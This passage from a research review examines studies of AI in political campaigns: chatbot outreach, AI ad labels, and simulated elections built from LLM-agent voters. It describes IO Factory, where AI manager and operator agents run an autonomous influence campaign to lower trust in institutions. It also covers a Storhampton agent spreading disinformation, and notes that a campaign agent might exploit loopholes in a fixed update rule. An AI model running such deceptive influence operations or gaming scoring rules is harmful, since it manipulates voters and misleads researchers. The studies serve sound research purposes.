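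*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* makes that comparison, with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in early 2026. The researchers also varied whether the human or the chatbot would give information or try to change the participant's mind. This created four groups of about 450 people in each country, so the researchers could estimate the effect of using AI separately from the effect of trying to persuade. Effects below are on seven-point scales.

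| | AI instead of a human: US | AI instead of a human: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Felt threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
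| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Using a chatbot damaged the organisation's image by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, at least as much as openly trying to persuade people did, but it didn't make people less willing to talk. A campaign that compared its chatbot with its volunteers only by how many voters agreed to a conversation would miss this damage.

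The researchers found no sign that a chatbot trying to persuade was more unpopular than the separate effects of using AI and trying to persuade would suggest, although they had predicted it would be. In the UK, using AI did about 0.63 points of extra damage when the contact was informational and 0.33 when it was persuasive, presumably because people already disliked a campaign that wanted to change their minds. A campaign that uses a chatbot only to answer questions may therefore have more goodwill to lose.

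An honest chatbot lowered opinions of its sponsor by half a point, while fake videos did the parties no measurable harm. This may be because the chatbot belonged to an unnamed campaign that disagreed with the participant on an issue they cared about, and participants had no earlier opinion of that campaign. They were also judging the organisation specifically in light of the contact. Invented candidates are more like the unnamed campaign than the parties, so a mock election will probably overstate how much using AI harms a well-known politician.

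### Labels on political advertisements

Some American states require a label on political ads made with AI. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University showed about a thousand people ads from fictional candidates, some labeled and some not. Viewers found the candidate less trustworthy and less appealing when the ad had a label, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Scott Brennen, who led the work, says in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI."

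An experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) varied the use of AI and the presence of an AI label separately. This design can test whether viewers dislike something about AI-made material itself, which comparing labelled with unlabelled advertisements can't show. The experiment used an advertisement for an invented mayoral election, in which a candidate praised himself and contrasted himself with his opponent. One version was ordinary, and the other had the same script but used AI to produce the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version also saw the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence."

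Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply as soon as the AI disclaimer appeared, and that the disclaimer caused mistrust even on the advertisement made without AI. Viewers paid closer attention after seeing it and became more sceptical of the message. People familiar with AI were less likely to lose trust.

The mistrust of the ordinary advertisement is the most informative result, because it must have come from the label. But the phrase "manipulated or generated" could describe either a faked scandal or a candidate's own script in a synthetic voice, so the label may suggest deception when there was none. The label "An AI system produced the voice in this advertisement" would better test how much honest use of AI harms a campaign. I would also like to see the effect sizes, which Campaigns & Elections doesn't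 give, particularly since political consultants have an interest in lighter labelling rules.

### Calling a true scandal fake

Brandt could also respond to the clinic post by calling it a fake. If the accusation is true but voters believe Brandt, Brandt benefits from what researchers call the "liar's dividend", the support a politician keeps by passing off a true scandal as misinformation. Adler may then face a backlash for lying, despite having told the truth.

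Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read a hypothetical response. In some responses the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in others he or she blamed the other side and asked supporters to rally round. Both raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or keeping quiet. They worked when people had read about the scandal but were largely ineffective when people had seen it on video.

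The result for video is the most likely to change, because it depends on people thinking that video is hard to fake, and that belief is likely to weaken as they see more convincing AI-made videos. The experiments also measured support for the accused politician but not for the accuser. A mock campaign could fairly easily measure both. Its designer could make the clinic story true, randomly vary whether Brandt apologises, says nothing or calls it a fake, and then measure trust in both candidates. Showing some voters independent evidence for the story afterwards would test whether being caught in a false denial reduces trust in Brandt more than the original scandal did.

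### Being told about AI and noticing it

Much of the evidence on AI use comes from vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that participants read and judge. In the outreach experiment, people spent about 20 seconds on the page and never talked to a chatbot. A vignette guarantees that participants know about the AI, whereas voters in an election would have to notice it, read a label or hear about it from someone else. But many viewers in the AAPC experiment missed the label when it was in small type, and the AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* also warns that voters sometimes don't see such labels.

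Suppose that knowing about the AI lowers trust in Adler by 0.5 points, and that one voter in five finds out. If the others don't react, the average loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points. An experiment in which everybody found out would overstate this loss fivefold, even if it measured each person's reaction perfectly.

Vignettes can also understate the damage to the campaign. Jungherr and colleagues note that a short text lacks the emotional force of a real video, and that in an actual campaign people would see such material repeatedly, read news coverage of it and talk about it with friends. If journalists exposed Adler's use of AI, far more than one voter in five might hear of it, and they would hear it described as a scandal.

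A better design would show four groups the same AI-made advertisement. Three groups would see it with no label, a small label or a large label, and the fourth would be told about the AI in advance. Researchers should ask about trust before asking whether participants noticed any AI, since the second question would make people suspicious. They should then compare the groups as assigned, rather than comparing people who noticed the AI with people who didn't.

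Real advertisements provide much less evidence. In 2026 an AI-generated advertisement attacked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. No published study appears to have measured whether it reduced support for Talarico or caused a backlash against its sponsors. A change in the polls would not establish either effect, because nobody can rerun the race without the advertisement.

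Researchers could still learn something by showing the advertisement to a random half of a sample of Texans and asking everyone for their opinions of Talarico and the sponsors. This would measure the effect of the whole advertisement, including its accusations against him. To isolate the effect of using AI, they would need a third group that saw the same accusations in an advertisement made without AI. Participants who had already seen the original would make these effects harder to measure, which is one reason to run the test with Adler and Brandt instead.

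## Building artificial voters and deciding how they change their minds

To build an artificial voter, a designer has to decide who the voter is, what they think at the start, whom they follow, which messages reach them, how a message changes their opinion, and how that opinion becomes a vote. The procedure for changing opinions, called the update rule, needs the most care because a designer can easily build the experiment's result into it.

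*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated mayoral election in an invented town called Storhampton. One candidate, Bill, promises new jobs and tax breaks for local industry. His opponent, Bradley, promises environmental regulation and larger social programmes. The voters are LLM agents built with Concordia, a software library that gives them memories and goals. They argue about the election on a real server running Mastodon, an open-source social network similar to X. Each run covers one simulated day in half-hour steps, and the researchers poll every voter at every step. Simulating a day with 20 agents cost about $10.

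### Profile and starting opinion

Each Storhampton voter has a name, a gender, a goal for the day and random scores on five personality traits. An LLM expands these into a life story, which the voter receives as memories. The researchers also tried replacing the personality scores with answers from a real survey of people's values, matched by age and gender, and got similar results.

Life stories make simulated voters seem more real, but the LLM invents most of their details. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects simulated election results. They started with profiles containing only census facts such as age, sex, race and state, then had LLMs add income and occupation, then politics and hobbies, and finally a free-form description. In simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections, the census-only profiles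 came closest to the real results. The more the LLM wrote, the further left the voters moved, until the Democrats won every state in one simulation of 2024. The same trend appeared when one model wrote the profiles and another played the voters.

In a mock election, this could give one candidate a lead before anyone has campaigned. Taking the voters' details from data is safer. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) based their voters on Twitter users from the 2022 Italian election. They inferred each user's political coalition from the politicians the user retweeted, and copied how often the user posted and how toxic the posts were. Even so, the artificial voters' posts varied less in tone and toxicity than the real ones.

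A designer can assign starting opinions or ask the voters for them. Composta and colleagues assigned each voter a number from −1 to 1 on each topic, and added a short written reason so that what the voter said would match the number. Puelma Touzel and colleagues let the voters work out their own preferences, which gave the candidate Bradley a clear lead at the start. They suspect this lead reflects the left-leaning bias that other studies have found in LLMs. Assigning opinions avoids an accidental lead, but the designer should still poll the voters before the first message to check that the LLM expresses the opinions it was given.

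### Who follows whom, and who sees what

Everyone in Storhampton follows both candidates. Any two voters follow each other with probability 0.2, and if they don't, each follows the other with probability 0.15. If the program makes one draw for each pair, a voter follows on average 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 32% of the other voters. That is about 6 people in a town of 20 and about 30 in a town of 100, so each account makes up a much smaller part of the feed in the larger town.

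Each voter opens Mastodon at five random times a day and has a 15% chance of opening it at every half-hour step, which comes to roughly a dozen visits. On each visit, voters read their feed and choose whether to post, reply, follow someone or do something else. A post that has dropped out of the feed by a voter's next visit has no direct effect on that voter.

The designer also has to decide how the feed appears in the prompt. An example prompt in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) gives the LLM the role of a 28-year-old man with long working hours and an interest in racial equality. It lists his close friends, the posts he recently liked, and the number of days until the election (11). It also states that he is more likely to engage with posts that are higher in the feed or come from people he follows. A finding that voters respond more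 to their friends would therefore only repeat the prompt.

### Numerical update rules

The oldest update rules represent an opinion as a number. In a bounded-confidence model, voters move only towards views near their own. The two standard versions come from *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues) and *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002).

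Suppose voters rate Brandt from 0 to 10 and ignore anyone whose rating is more than 2 points from their own. If a voter at 4 meets a voter at 5, both move to 4.5. If the voter at 4 meets one at 9, neither changes. With *x* and *y* as the two ratings and *ε* as the threshold, the rule is:

new *x* = (*x* + *y*) / 2 if |*x* − *y*| ≤ *ε*; otherwise *x* stays the same

In this version, by Deffuant and colleagues, voters meet in random pairs. Hegselmann and Krause's voters move to the average of all the opinions within their threshold at once. In both models the threshold largely determines the outcome. A wide threshold leads everybody to agree, while a narrow one splits the population into clusters that no longer influence each other. Deffuant and colleagues estimate the largest number of clusters at about 1/(2*ε*) when opinions run from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 2 points out of 10 would leave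 two or three.

When all voters have the same threshold, the rule moves the two voters in each pair by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average opinion never changes, as Lorenz (2007) points out in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*. A campaign can shift the average only if the designer exempts the campaigners from the rule, so that they influence voters but never change their own minds. The rule also never moves voters away from a message, so an attack cannot backfire. Because the rule ignores what a message says, the designer also has to assign the clinic post a number.

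The Friedkin–Johnsen model instead represents stubbornness as a permanent pull towards each voter's starting opinion. Suppose a voter starts at 6 and gives equal weight to that opinion and to the average opinion of the people they follow, which is 4. The voter moves to 5 and stays there while that average remains 4. Under plain averaging, they would eventually reach 4. The pull lets disagreement last even though voters keep influencing one another.

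Numerical rules take little compute, and anyone can check them by hand. Some simulations still use them even when LLMs write the messages. For example, *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) uses bounded confidence to update beliefs.

### An LLM that rewrites its own opinion

An alternative is to let the LLM decide how a message changes the voter's mind. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did this with ten agents played by GPT-3.5. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and described its own view. A separate model converted that description into a score from −2 to 2, and both agents added the exchange to their memories.

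The topics, such as whether global warming is a hoax, had known answers. Opinions started evenly spread around zero. After the discussion, average agreement was −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones. Even when all ten agents started out strongly believing that global warming was a hoax, they ended at −1.3. Agents prompted to dismiss contradictory information kept more of their disagreement. The standard deviation of their final opinions on false claims was 1.24, compared with 0.60 without that instruction.

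GPT-3.5 is an old model, and an invented election removes part of this problem because no LLM has learned from its training data whether Brandt closed a clinic. Training can still affect how an LLM responds to environmental regulation or to politicians who attack each other.

Storhampton uses this kind of rule. The LLM retrieves a voter's memories of each candidate, summarises them and combines the summary with recent events and the voter's personality to produce a current opinion. The voters have no stored opinion score. Puelma Touzel and colleagues ran three versions of the election with GPT-4o mini.

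| Version | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Bradley's early lead disappeared | Much the same, with smaller fluctuations |
| All voters care only about "having a stable job", not the environment | Bill led from the start | Bill led from the start |
| One voter, Glenn, promotes Bill using disinformation | Bradley's lead was nearly gone after five steps | Much like the control |

The researchers think that Glenn's influence was diluted in the larger town and that the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population. Their explanation fits the network, since Glenn competes for attention with about five times as many accounts there. But the evidence is weak, because the paper appears to report a single run for each version and size, and in a town of 20 one voter accounts for at least 5 percentage points. Bradley's lead also disappeared in the control, so Glenn at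 most made it disappear sooner. The demonstration shows that the system works and that a belief written into every profile can decide the election, but it gives no reliable estimate of what one manipulator can do.

Researchers disagree about whether LLM voters behave like the older numerical models. Composta and colleagues ran a Friedkin–Johnsen calculation alongside their LLM voters and found that opinions developed similarly in both, but *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that LLM opinions change more sharply. It also cites one study in which LLM agents did not reach the consensus that simple averaging predicts, and two in which numerical models described small groups of LLMs well.

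The greater difficulty for a testbed is that the designer cannot set how persuadable a voter is. The designer can describe a voter as stubborn, but nobody can predict whether the LLM will then simulate someone who slightly resists new arguments or someone who refuses to listen at all.

### An LLM judge with a fixed formula

A third approach divides the work. An LLM reads the message and scores it, and a fixed formula turns the score into a change of opinion. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, store each agent's opinion outside the LLM as a probability between 0 and 1. One LLM call writes what the agent says. Another reads the text and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports one side. The core of the update is:

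new opinion = (1 − *η*) × old opinion + *η* × score

The designer gives each agent a stubbornness value, *κ*. When an agent hears its first message, its opinion moves a fraction *η* = 1/(*κ* + 1) of the way towards the message's score. For example, an agent at 0.5 that hears a message with a score of 0.9 moves to 0.7 if *κ* is 1, but only to about 0.52 if *κ* is 16. Old evidence fades over time, which pulls agents back towards their starting opinions. When the researchers turned the fading off, even a population with two stubborn camps drifted into near-agreement.

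Akbar and colleagues tested whether the stubbornness setting still works when agents communicate in language. Using four different LLMs, they estimated each group's stubbornness by comparing the speaker's stored opinion with the listener's change of opinion. The estimates always ranked the groups correctly, although the agents behaved as if they were somewhat less stubborn than specified. That is a useful degree of control, but the test involved only 20 agents discussing one invented topic, and the researchers did not compare the agents with people.

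### How a post changes an opinion in IO Factory

IO Factory uses a judge and a formula to simulate a whole influence campaign. Olejnik and colleagues divide its actors into three groups. *Civilians* are ordinary users whose opinions the researchers measure. *Operators* are AI agents with public accounts and private campaign instructions. The *manager* is an AI agent that reads progress summaries and guides the operators but never posts. A campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the population to a final evaluation, and the manager can send it back to an earlier phase.

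A post has to get through several stages before it can change anyone's opinion:

1. An operator's LLM proposes an action, and a separate call writes the text. The control program checks that the operator has permission to take that action in the current phase.
2. The platform stores the post, and its feed or search rules decide who can see it.
3. If a civilian encounters the post, the program records an exposure.
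4. An LLM judge reads the post against a definition of the opinion under study. For trust in public institutions, for example, the definition describes the top of the scale as competent and fair and the bottom as corrupt or abusive. The judge rates the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, and its own confidence.
5. A fixed formula calculates the change in that civilian's opinion, which may be zero.

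The program links the records from every stage, so a researcher can start with a change in opinion and trace it back to a particular post. The formula multiplies seven terms:

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Suppose a civilian sees the clinic post, and the opinion being studied is the civilian's trust in Brandt, from 0 to 10. The values here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
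| *p* | How persuasive the judge considers the post | 0.6 |
| *τ* | How much this voter trusts the account that posted it | 0.5 |
| *u* | How strongly this voter responds to messages in general | 1 |
| *r* | Weight for repetition, which falls each time the voter sees the same post | 0.5 |
| *λ* | Update rate that the designer has set for this opinion | 0.2 |
| *d* | Direction in which the post points | −1 |
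| *γ* | The judge's confidence in its reading | 0.8 |

The change is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.024, so a voter's trust in Brandt falls from 6 to 5.976. If a change would take a voter below 0 or above 10, the program sets the value to 0 or 10.

The repetition weight is *ρ* raised to the number of earlier exposures, where *ρ* is a decay factor, and the weight has a set minimum. If *ρ* is 0.5, the example describes the voter's second look at the post. The first look would have lowered trust by 0.048, and the third would lower it by 0.012. Without a minimum, repeating the post could never lower trust in Brandt by more than 0.096 points in total. With a minimum weight of 0.1, every exposure from the fifth on would lower trust by 0.0048, so a campaign could bring trust down to zero and win by repeating the post enough times.

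The formula contains no term for the voter's current opinion, so a loyal Brandt supporter and an undecided voter lose the same amount of trust in Brandt if they have the same response weight and trust the source equally. The designer would have to lower one of those values for supporters to produce loyalty like that Redlawsk and colleagues saw in Iowa. A voter also can't react against a post by trusting Brandt more. To detect backlash, the simulation would need a separate score for trust in Adler and a rule for when an attack lowers it.

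### What IO Factory's gains measure

Olejnik and colleagues tested two campaigns. One tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Olejnik writes in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that they based these targets on documented influence operations. For each campaign, the researchers ran 13 matched pairs of simulations with 10,000 civilians. One run in each pair also had a manager and 1,000 operators, and the other was a baseline with no campaign. The runs used the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B.

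| Target | Gain over baseline (0–10 scale) | Exposures that changed an opinion | Civilian posts about the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the campaigns moved opinion consistently across repeated runs of the simulation. This doesn't show whether people would respond the same way, because persuasion is built into the formula. Once the judge has rated a post as relevant, persuasive and pointing towards the target, the civilian moves that way unless one of the weights is zero or the opinion is already at the end of the scale. Doubling the update rate would double the effect of each exposure, and nobody has calibrated that rate against data from people.

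The experiment tests whether the campaign process works. It could have failed if the operators had written about the wrong subject, if the feed had hidden their posts, or if the judge had found the posts irrelevant. The gains show that none of these problems occurred often enough to stop the campaign. Olejnik and colleagues say clearly that their results do not estimate real persuasion. Olejnik makes the stronger claim that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". The simulation supports this for planning, posting and adjusting to feedback, but only on a platform where the software supplied the agents with accounts and measured their progress for them.

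The larger gain against public institutions does not show that trust in institutions is more fragile than attitudes to Russia. Civilians in that experiment had about 60 recorded exposures each, compared with about 50 in the other, and a much larger share of those exposures changed an opinion. On average, each civilian changed opinion roughly 54 times on public institutions, 17 times on Russia and 15 times on insects. One likely reason is the broad definition of public institutions, which lets the judge count many ordinary political posts as relevant. A narrower definition might have produced a smaller gain from the same campaign.

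An average can also hide uneven effects. Only about half the civilians had a recorded interaction involving an operator's account. In the institutions experiment, the researchers' measure of how much opinions varied rose from 3.87 in the baseline to 4.71 with the campaign, so some civilians must have moved much further than others.

A larger simulation included 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to show that the software could handle a population of that size. Olejnik describes its results as consistent with those of the smaller runs, but the evidence for the gains comes from the 13 pairs.

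### From opinion to vote

IO Factory simulates only opinions, but an election simulation also needs a rule for turning opinions into votes. Puelma Touzel and colleagues asked each Storhampton voter to name a candidate in one word, and separately to rate both candidates from 1 to 10. The voting question, as worded, doesn't give voters the option of not voting. With polls every half hour, the designer should also keep the answers out of the voters' memories, since an LLM that can see its last 20 answers may repeat them to stay consistent.

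If a formula tracks trust, the designer could have each voter choose the candidate they trust more. Suppose an attack lowers everyone's trust in Brandt by 0.336 points. Brandt then loses only the voters who had trusted Brandt more than Adler by less than that amount. Brandt's support falls by 1 point if they make up 1% of the electorate and by 10 points if they make up 10%. The same drop in trust can therefore decide one election and barely affect another. Asking for a probability of voting for each candidate, as Zhou and colleagues did in FlockVote, makes the result less dependent on voters who trust both candidates almost equally.

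### The choices that matter most

The LLM can matter more than any other design choice. When Akbar and colleagues made all their agents extremely easy to persuade, the population should have settled near its average starting opinion of 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4 and came close with GPT-5.4 mini (0.44), but it settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, even though the formula and starting opinions were the same. The LLMs slightly distorted opinions when writing or reading messages, and these errors accumulated because the agents believed nearly everything they heard, whereas stubborn agents were less affected.

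The researchers had already calibrated each judge on 100 messages scored by one person, but this corrected only overconfidence, not a lean towards one side. A researcher using a judge should therefore have several people score a sample of messages and check for errors that favour one candidate. IO Factory needs this check too, especially since Gemma both wrote the posts and judged them.

The effects of prompt wording are harder to predict. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated an epidemic in which 100 agents decide each day whether to stay at home. Changing "knows about" the virus to "is aware of" it made no significant difference. Changing "knows" to "learns" made the agents more cautious, and such a small edit could easily go unnoticed between two versions of an experiment. Telling the agents that they had enough savings also changed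 their behaviour, but giving them different names did not.

The update rule needs to be tested by direct comparison, and *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) is a good example of how to do this. It compares Llama 3.2 agents with a Friedkin–Johnsen calculation while keeping the population, the network and the number of biased agents fixed, so any difference must come from how the neutral agents update their opinions. The other design choices need similar checks.

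| Choice | Check |
|---|---|
| Profile | Remove the LLM-written life stories and rerun the election with census facts alone |
| Starting opinion | Swap the candidates' policies and see whether the early lead follows the policies or the names |
| Population size | Keep the manipulators' share constant, with five Glenns among 100 agents instead of one |
| Feed | Show the same posts in a random order |
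| Update rule | Replace only the rule, then halve and double each constant the designer chose |
| LLM | Change the model that writes messages and the model that judges them, one at a time |
| Prompt | Use several paraphrases and report the range of results |
| Vote | Add the option of abstaining, and vary how close a contest must be before a voter uses it |

Each check needs several runs, which is practical in small simulated towns because they take little compute. A researcher can then repeat the most important checks at full size.

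Composta and colleagues varied the LLM, the feed and the starting network, which ranged from no connections to everyone following everyone. They ran each combination ten times with 100 voters over 21 simulated days and found no significant changes. The result could be robust, or the voters could be insensitive to things that ought to matter, and Composta and colleagues conclude that the voters need more careful modelling. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by including one change that should certainly have an effect, such as telling every voter to care only about having a stable job. If the vote still doesn't change, the voters are not responding to their circumstances, and the other checks are not evidence that the result is robust.

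## Representing reputation among artificial agents

IO Factory multiplies the effect of each post by the voter's trust in the account that posted it. A testbed for scandals also needs rules for where that trust comes from and what can destroy it.

A simulated campaign can show a reputation effect only if voters remember what each candidate has done and use it to judge how honest that candidate is. Without memory, a lie told one day can't damage a candidate's reputation the next. Accusations also need a way to spread, and voters need a way to check them, because otherwise they can't tell true accusations from false ones. Finally, a candidate who loses trust must lose something as a result, such as votes or the ability to persuade people later.

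### A game about who is honest

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models agents that run on formulas, not LLMs, and talk only about how honest each of them is. Every agent has a fixed honesty, so an agent at 0.8 tells the truth in 80% of its statements. An agent's reputation is the average of the other agents' estimates of its honesty, and each agent tries to raise its own reputation.

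In every round, each agent starts one conversation:

1. It picks a partner and a topic, which can be a third agent, the partner or itself.
2. It either gives its real opinion of the topic or lies. A lie starts from what the speaker thinks the listener already believes. The speaker then shifts this upwards for itself and its friends, and downwards for its enemies. A friend is an agent that has recently spoken better of it than most others do.
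3. The partner replies on the same topic.
4. Both decide how far to believe what they heard, then update their opinions of the speaker and the topic.

An agent stores its opinion of another as two counts, *h* honest statements and *l* lies:

estimated honesty = (*h* + 1) / (*h* + *l* + 2)

A stranger starts at 1/2. If a voter has counted 7 honest statements and 5 lies from Adler, the estimate is 8/14, or 0.57.

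The listener seldom knows whether a statement is a lie. Speakers reveal one lie in ten, which the researchers call blushing. If a speaker describes itself as worse than the listener thought, the listener treats this as a confession and fully believes it. In other cases, the listener weighs the speaker's reputation against how surprising the message is compared with other recent messages. The listener's belief in a message from a speaker with a reputation of 0.9 is still 50% when the message looks nine times likelier to be a lie than the truth, but a message from a speaker at 0.1 must look nine times likelier to be the truth to be believed as much.

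Suppose Adler, with those counts of 7 and 5, now boasts of 23 honest statements and only 1 lie. The result depends on how likely the listener thinks it is that the boast is honest:

| Chance that the boast is honest | New counts (honest, lies) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 and 6 | 0.82 |
| 57% | 4.0 and 1.2 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 4.6 and 3.3 | 0.57 |

The counts shrink in the last two rows. The listener should conclude that Adler is either very honest or a liar, but two counts can't record both possibilities and how likely each one is. The listener therefore stores the pair of counts that loses the least information. After a boast that the listener hardly believes, Adler's rating stays at 0.57, but the listener is less sure of it, so the next message can change it more easily.

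### How a liar gets a good name

The main comparison has three agents. Black tells the truth 97% of the time, Cyan 80%, and Red much less often than either. Enßlin and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of Red's strategies. Red lies in every statement except under the ordinary strategy, and from the clever strategy onwards it is also better at working out what the others believe.

| Red's strategy | What Red does | Red's reputation |
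|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chooses partners and topics at random | About 0.2 on average |
| Deceptive | Lies every time | About 0.4 |
| Clever | Lies every time, but fits its lies more closely to the others' beliefs | About 0.4 |
| Manipulative | Flatters its listeners, preferring the least trusted | Highest average; above 0.95 nearly five times as often as clever |
| Dominant | Praises itself, preferring the most trusted listeners | About 0.4, but above 0.95 ten times as often as clever |
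| Destructive | Runs down its enemies to the most trusted listeners, and never blushes | About 0.45, seldom very high or very low |

The destructive strategy is the closest to a smear campaign. Red often finished ahead of the other agents with it because their reputations collapsed. In groups of four or five agents, it gave Red a higher average than flattery or self-praise did. A testbed that recorded only which agent was most trusted would not show that collapse.

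Black did badly even when Red used no special strategy. Its reputation averaged about 0.65 across two distinct outcomes, one near 0.93 and the other near 0.33. Enßlin and colleagues call the low-reputation outcome the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Liars fit their messages to what the listener already thinks, so they cause little surprise. Black says what it believes, and its honest statements sound like lies once the group's opinion has drifted away from its own. The syndrome occurred substantially more often when a dominant Red had won over the group.

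The same rule would make Brandt seem dishonest for truthfully denying the clinic story to voters who already believed it. This may well happen to real candidates, but the game is weak evidence that it does, because its designers chose to make surprising messages suspicious. Using the rule for artificial voters puts every honest candidate with unwelcome news at a disadvantage before the campaign starts.

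Under this rule, repetition can also raise trust among sceptical listeners. In one test, Red kept telling isolated listeners that it was almost perfectly honest. Two listeners who did not already trust Red trusted it even less at first. After five rounds their trust began to rise, because so many shocking claims had raised the level of surprise they treated as normal. The most sceptical listener was affected most, although the effect eventually wore off. In IO Factory, by contrast, each repetition counts for less than the one before. The two simulations could therefore lead to opposite advice about repeating a smear, and nobody has fitted either rule to data from people. Enßlin and colleagues describe their numerical results as "possible scenarios", not proofs, because tiny differences between runs can grow into different outcomes.

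Later versions of the game are larger and have more capable liars. *Upscaling Reputation Communication Simulations* (2022) has 50 agents who prefer to talk to friends and acquaintances and can address several listeners at once. The least honest agent has more contacts than average and is usually better informed about the others, even though no agent uses a special strategy. In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026), an agent that never tells the truth ends with a reputation of about 0.4 if it otherwise behaves like the others, but typically reaches 0.5 to 0.95 as a mass influencer in a dense network.

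In *Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation*, Sigler, Kainz and colleagues (2023) let one agent imagine how its listener would react before it chose between the truth and a lie. It told the truth in only about 14% of conversations, yet the other agents estimated its honesty at around 50%. In some runs it exposed its dishonesty and failed completely. It did better when it guessed the others' beliefs more accurately.

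Sigler and colleagues also noticed that this agent could gain by telling a slightly unflattering lie about itself. The listener mistook the lie for a confession and recorded it as certainly honest, which outweighed the small damage from the content. This works only because of the confession rule. An AI campaign agent that runs long enough against a fixed update rule may well find a similar loophole, which a researcher could easily mistake for a discovery about persuasion.

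### ElecTwit's scandals

In *ElecTwit*, a candidate's reputation exists only in what the LLMs read and write, because voters have no stored honesty score for the candidates. Each agent keeps a diary as its long-term memory, adding an entry whenever it votes or uses the platform. It summarizes the day's entries in the evening and receives the summary on later days. Bao used eight LLMs for the 16 voters and three of those eight for the two candidates.

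The 11 runs produced 6,692 posts, 36,345 comments and 30,840 likes. A separate LLM checked every post and comment for 25 persuasion techniques and applied 125,254 labels, or nearly three per message. Appeals to credibility were the most common, with 18,126 labels, followed by appeals to logic and to emotion, then vagueness and distraction. The labels record which techniques the agents tried, but they don't measure whether a message changed a vote. Models that posted more also received more labels.

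In the six runs with identical voter profiles, Gemini 2.5 Flash was unbeaten, GPT-4.1-mini won two of its four contests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost all four of its. Two of the six contests between Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini with changing profiles were ties. One run belongs to both groups, so there were 11 runs in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the most successful candidate, and it also played the eventor, which wrote the news and scandals, in every run. With Bao's design, we can't rule out that this helped Gemini's candidate.

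Although nobody had planned it, the voters also began asking candidates for "ink", which Bao takes to mean signed, written policy documents. In at least one run this became an obsession, with the slogan "no ink, no vote". One voter wrote, "Scandal or not, my 3 demands still stand", and asked for a border wall plan, a spending blueprint and a veto on green taxes. Another agent insisted that the ink existed and gave a day and time for it, while a third called a candidate's ink meaningless without document numbers.

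The voters had in effect invented a test of honesty, but the platform gave them no way to carry it out. Agents could post, reply, like and vote, but they couldn't produce a signed document, so a candidate could only claim to have one. All 16 voters also read the same feed, so one phrase can spread through the whole group, and a run with 16 voters is statistically closer to one observation than to 16.

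Bao included the scandals to test doubt and trust, and the agents did use them against each other. One told a rival that the scandal had "just nuked your moral high ground". But every run included scandals, so the experiment can't show how much they hurt a candidate. Comparing the polls before and after day 4 wouldn't show this either, because the scandal always hits whoever is ahead, and a candidate whose lead was partly luck will tend to slip back anyway. The eventor also decided for itself whether its news was true, so a voter who rejected a scandal can't be scored as right or wrong.

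### Reputations that last from game to game

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied a setting in which a good reputation brings a clear reward. GPT-5.1 agents played 188 games of Avalon, a party game with hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are secretly good and two are evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on the team, and an evil player who gets onto it can secretly sabotage the mission. Evil wins if three missions fail. Good wins if three succeed, unless evil then identifies Merlin, a good player who knew from the start who was evil.

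The game reveals all roles at the end. Each agent then writes a short assessment of its own play and an observation about every other player, and keeps these notes for later games. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row. Ellawela found 105 remarks in which these agents used past games to justify a choice.

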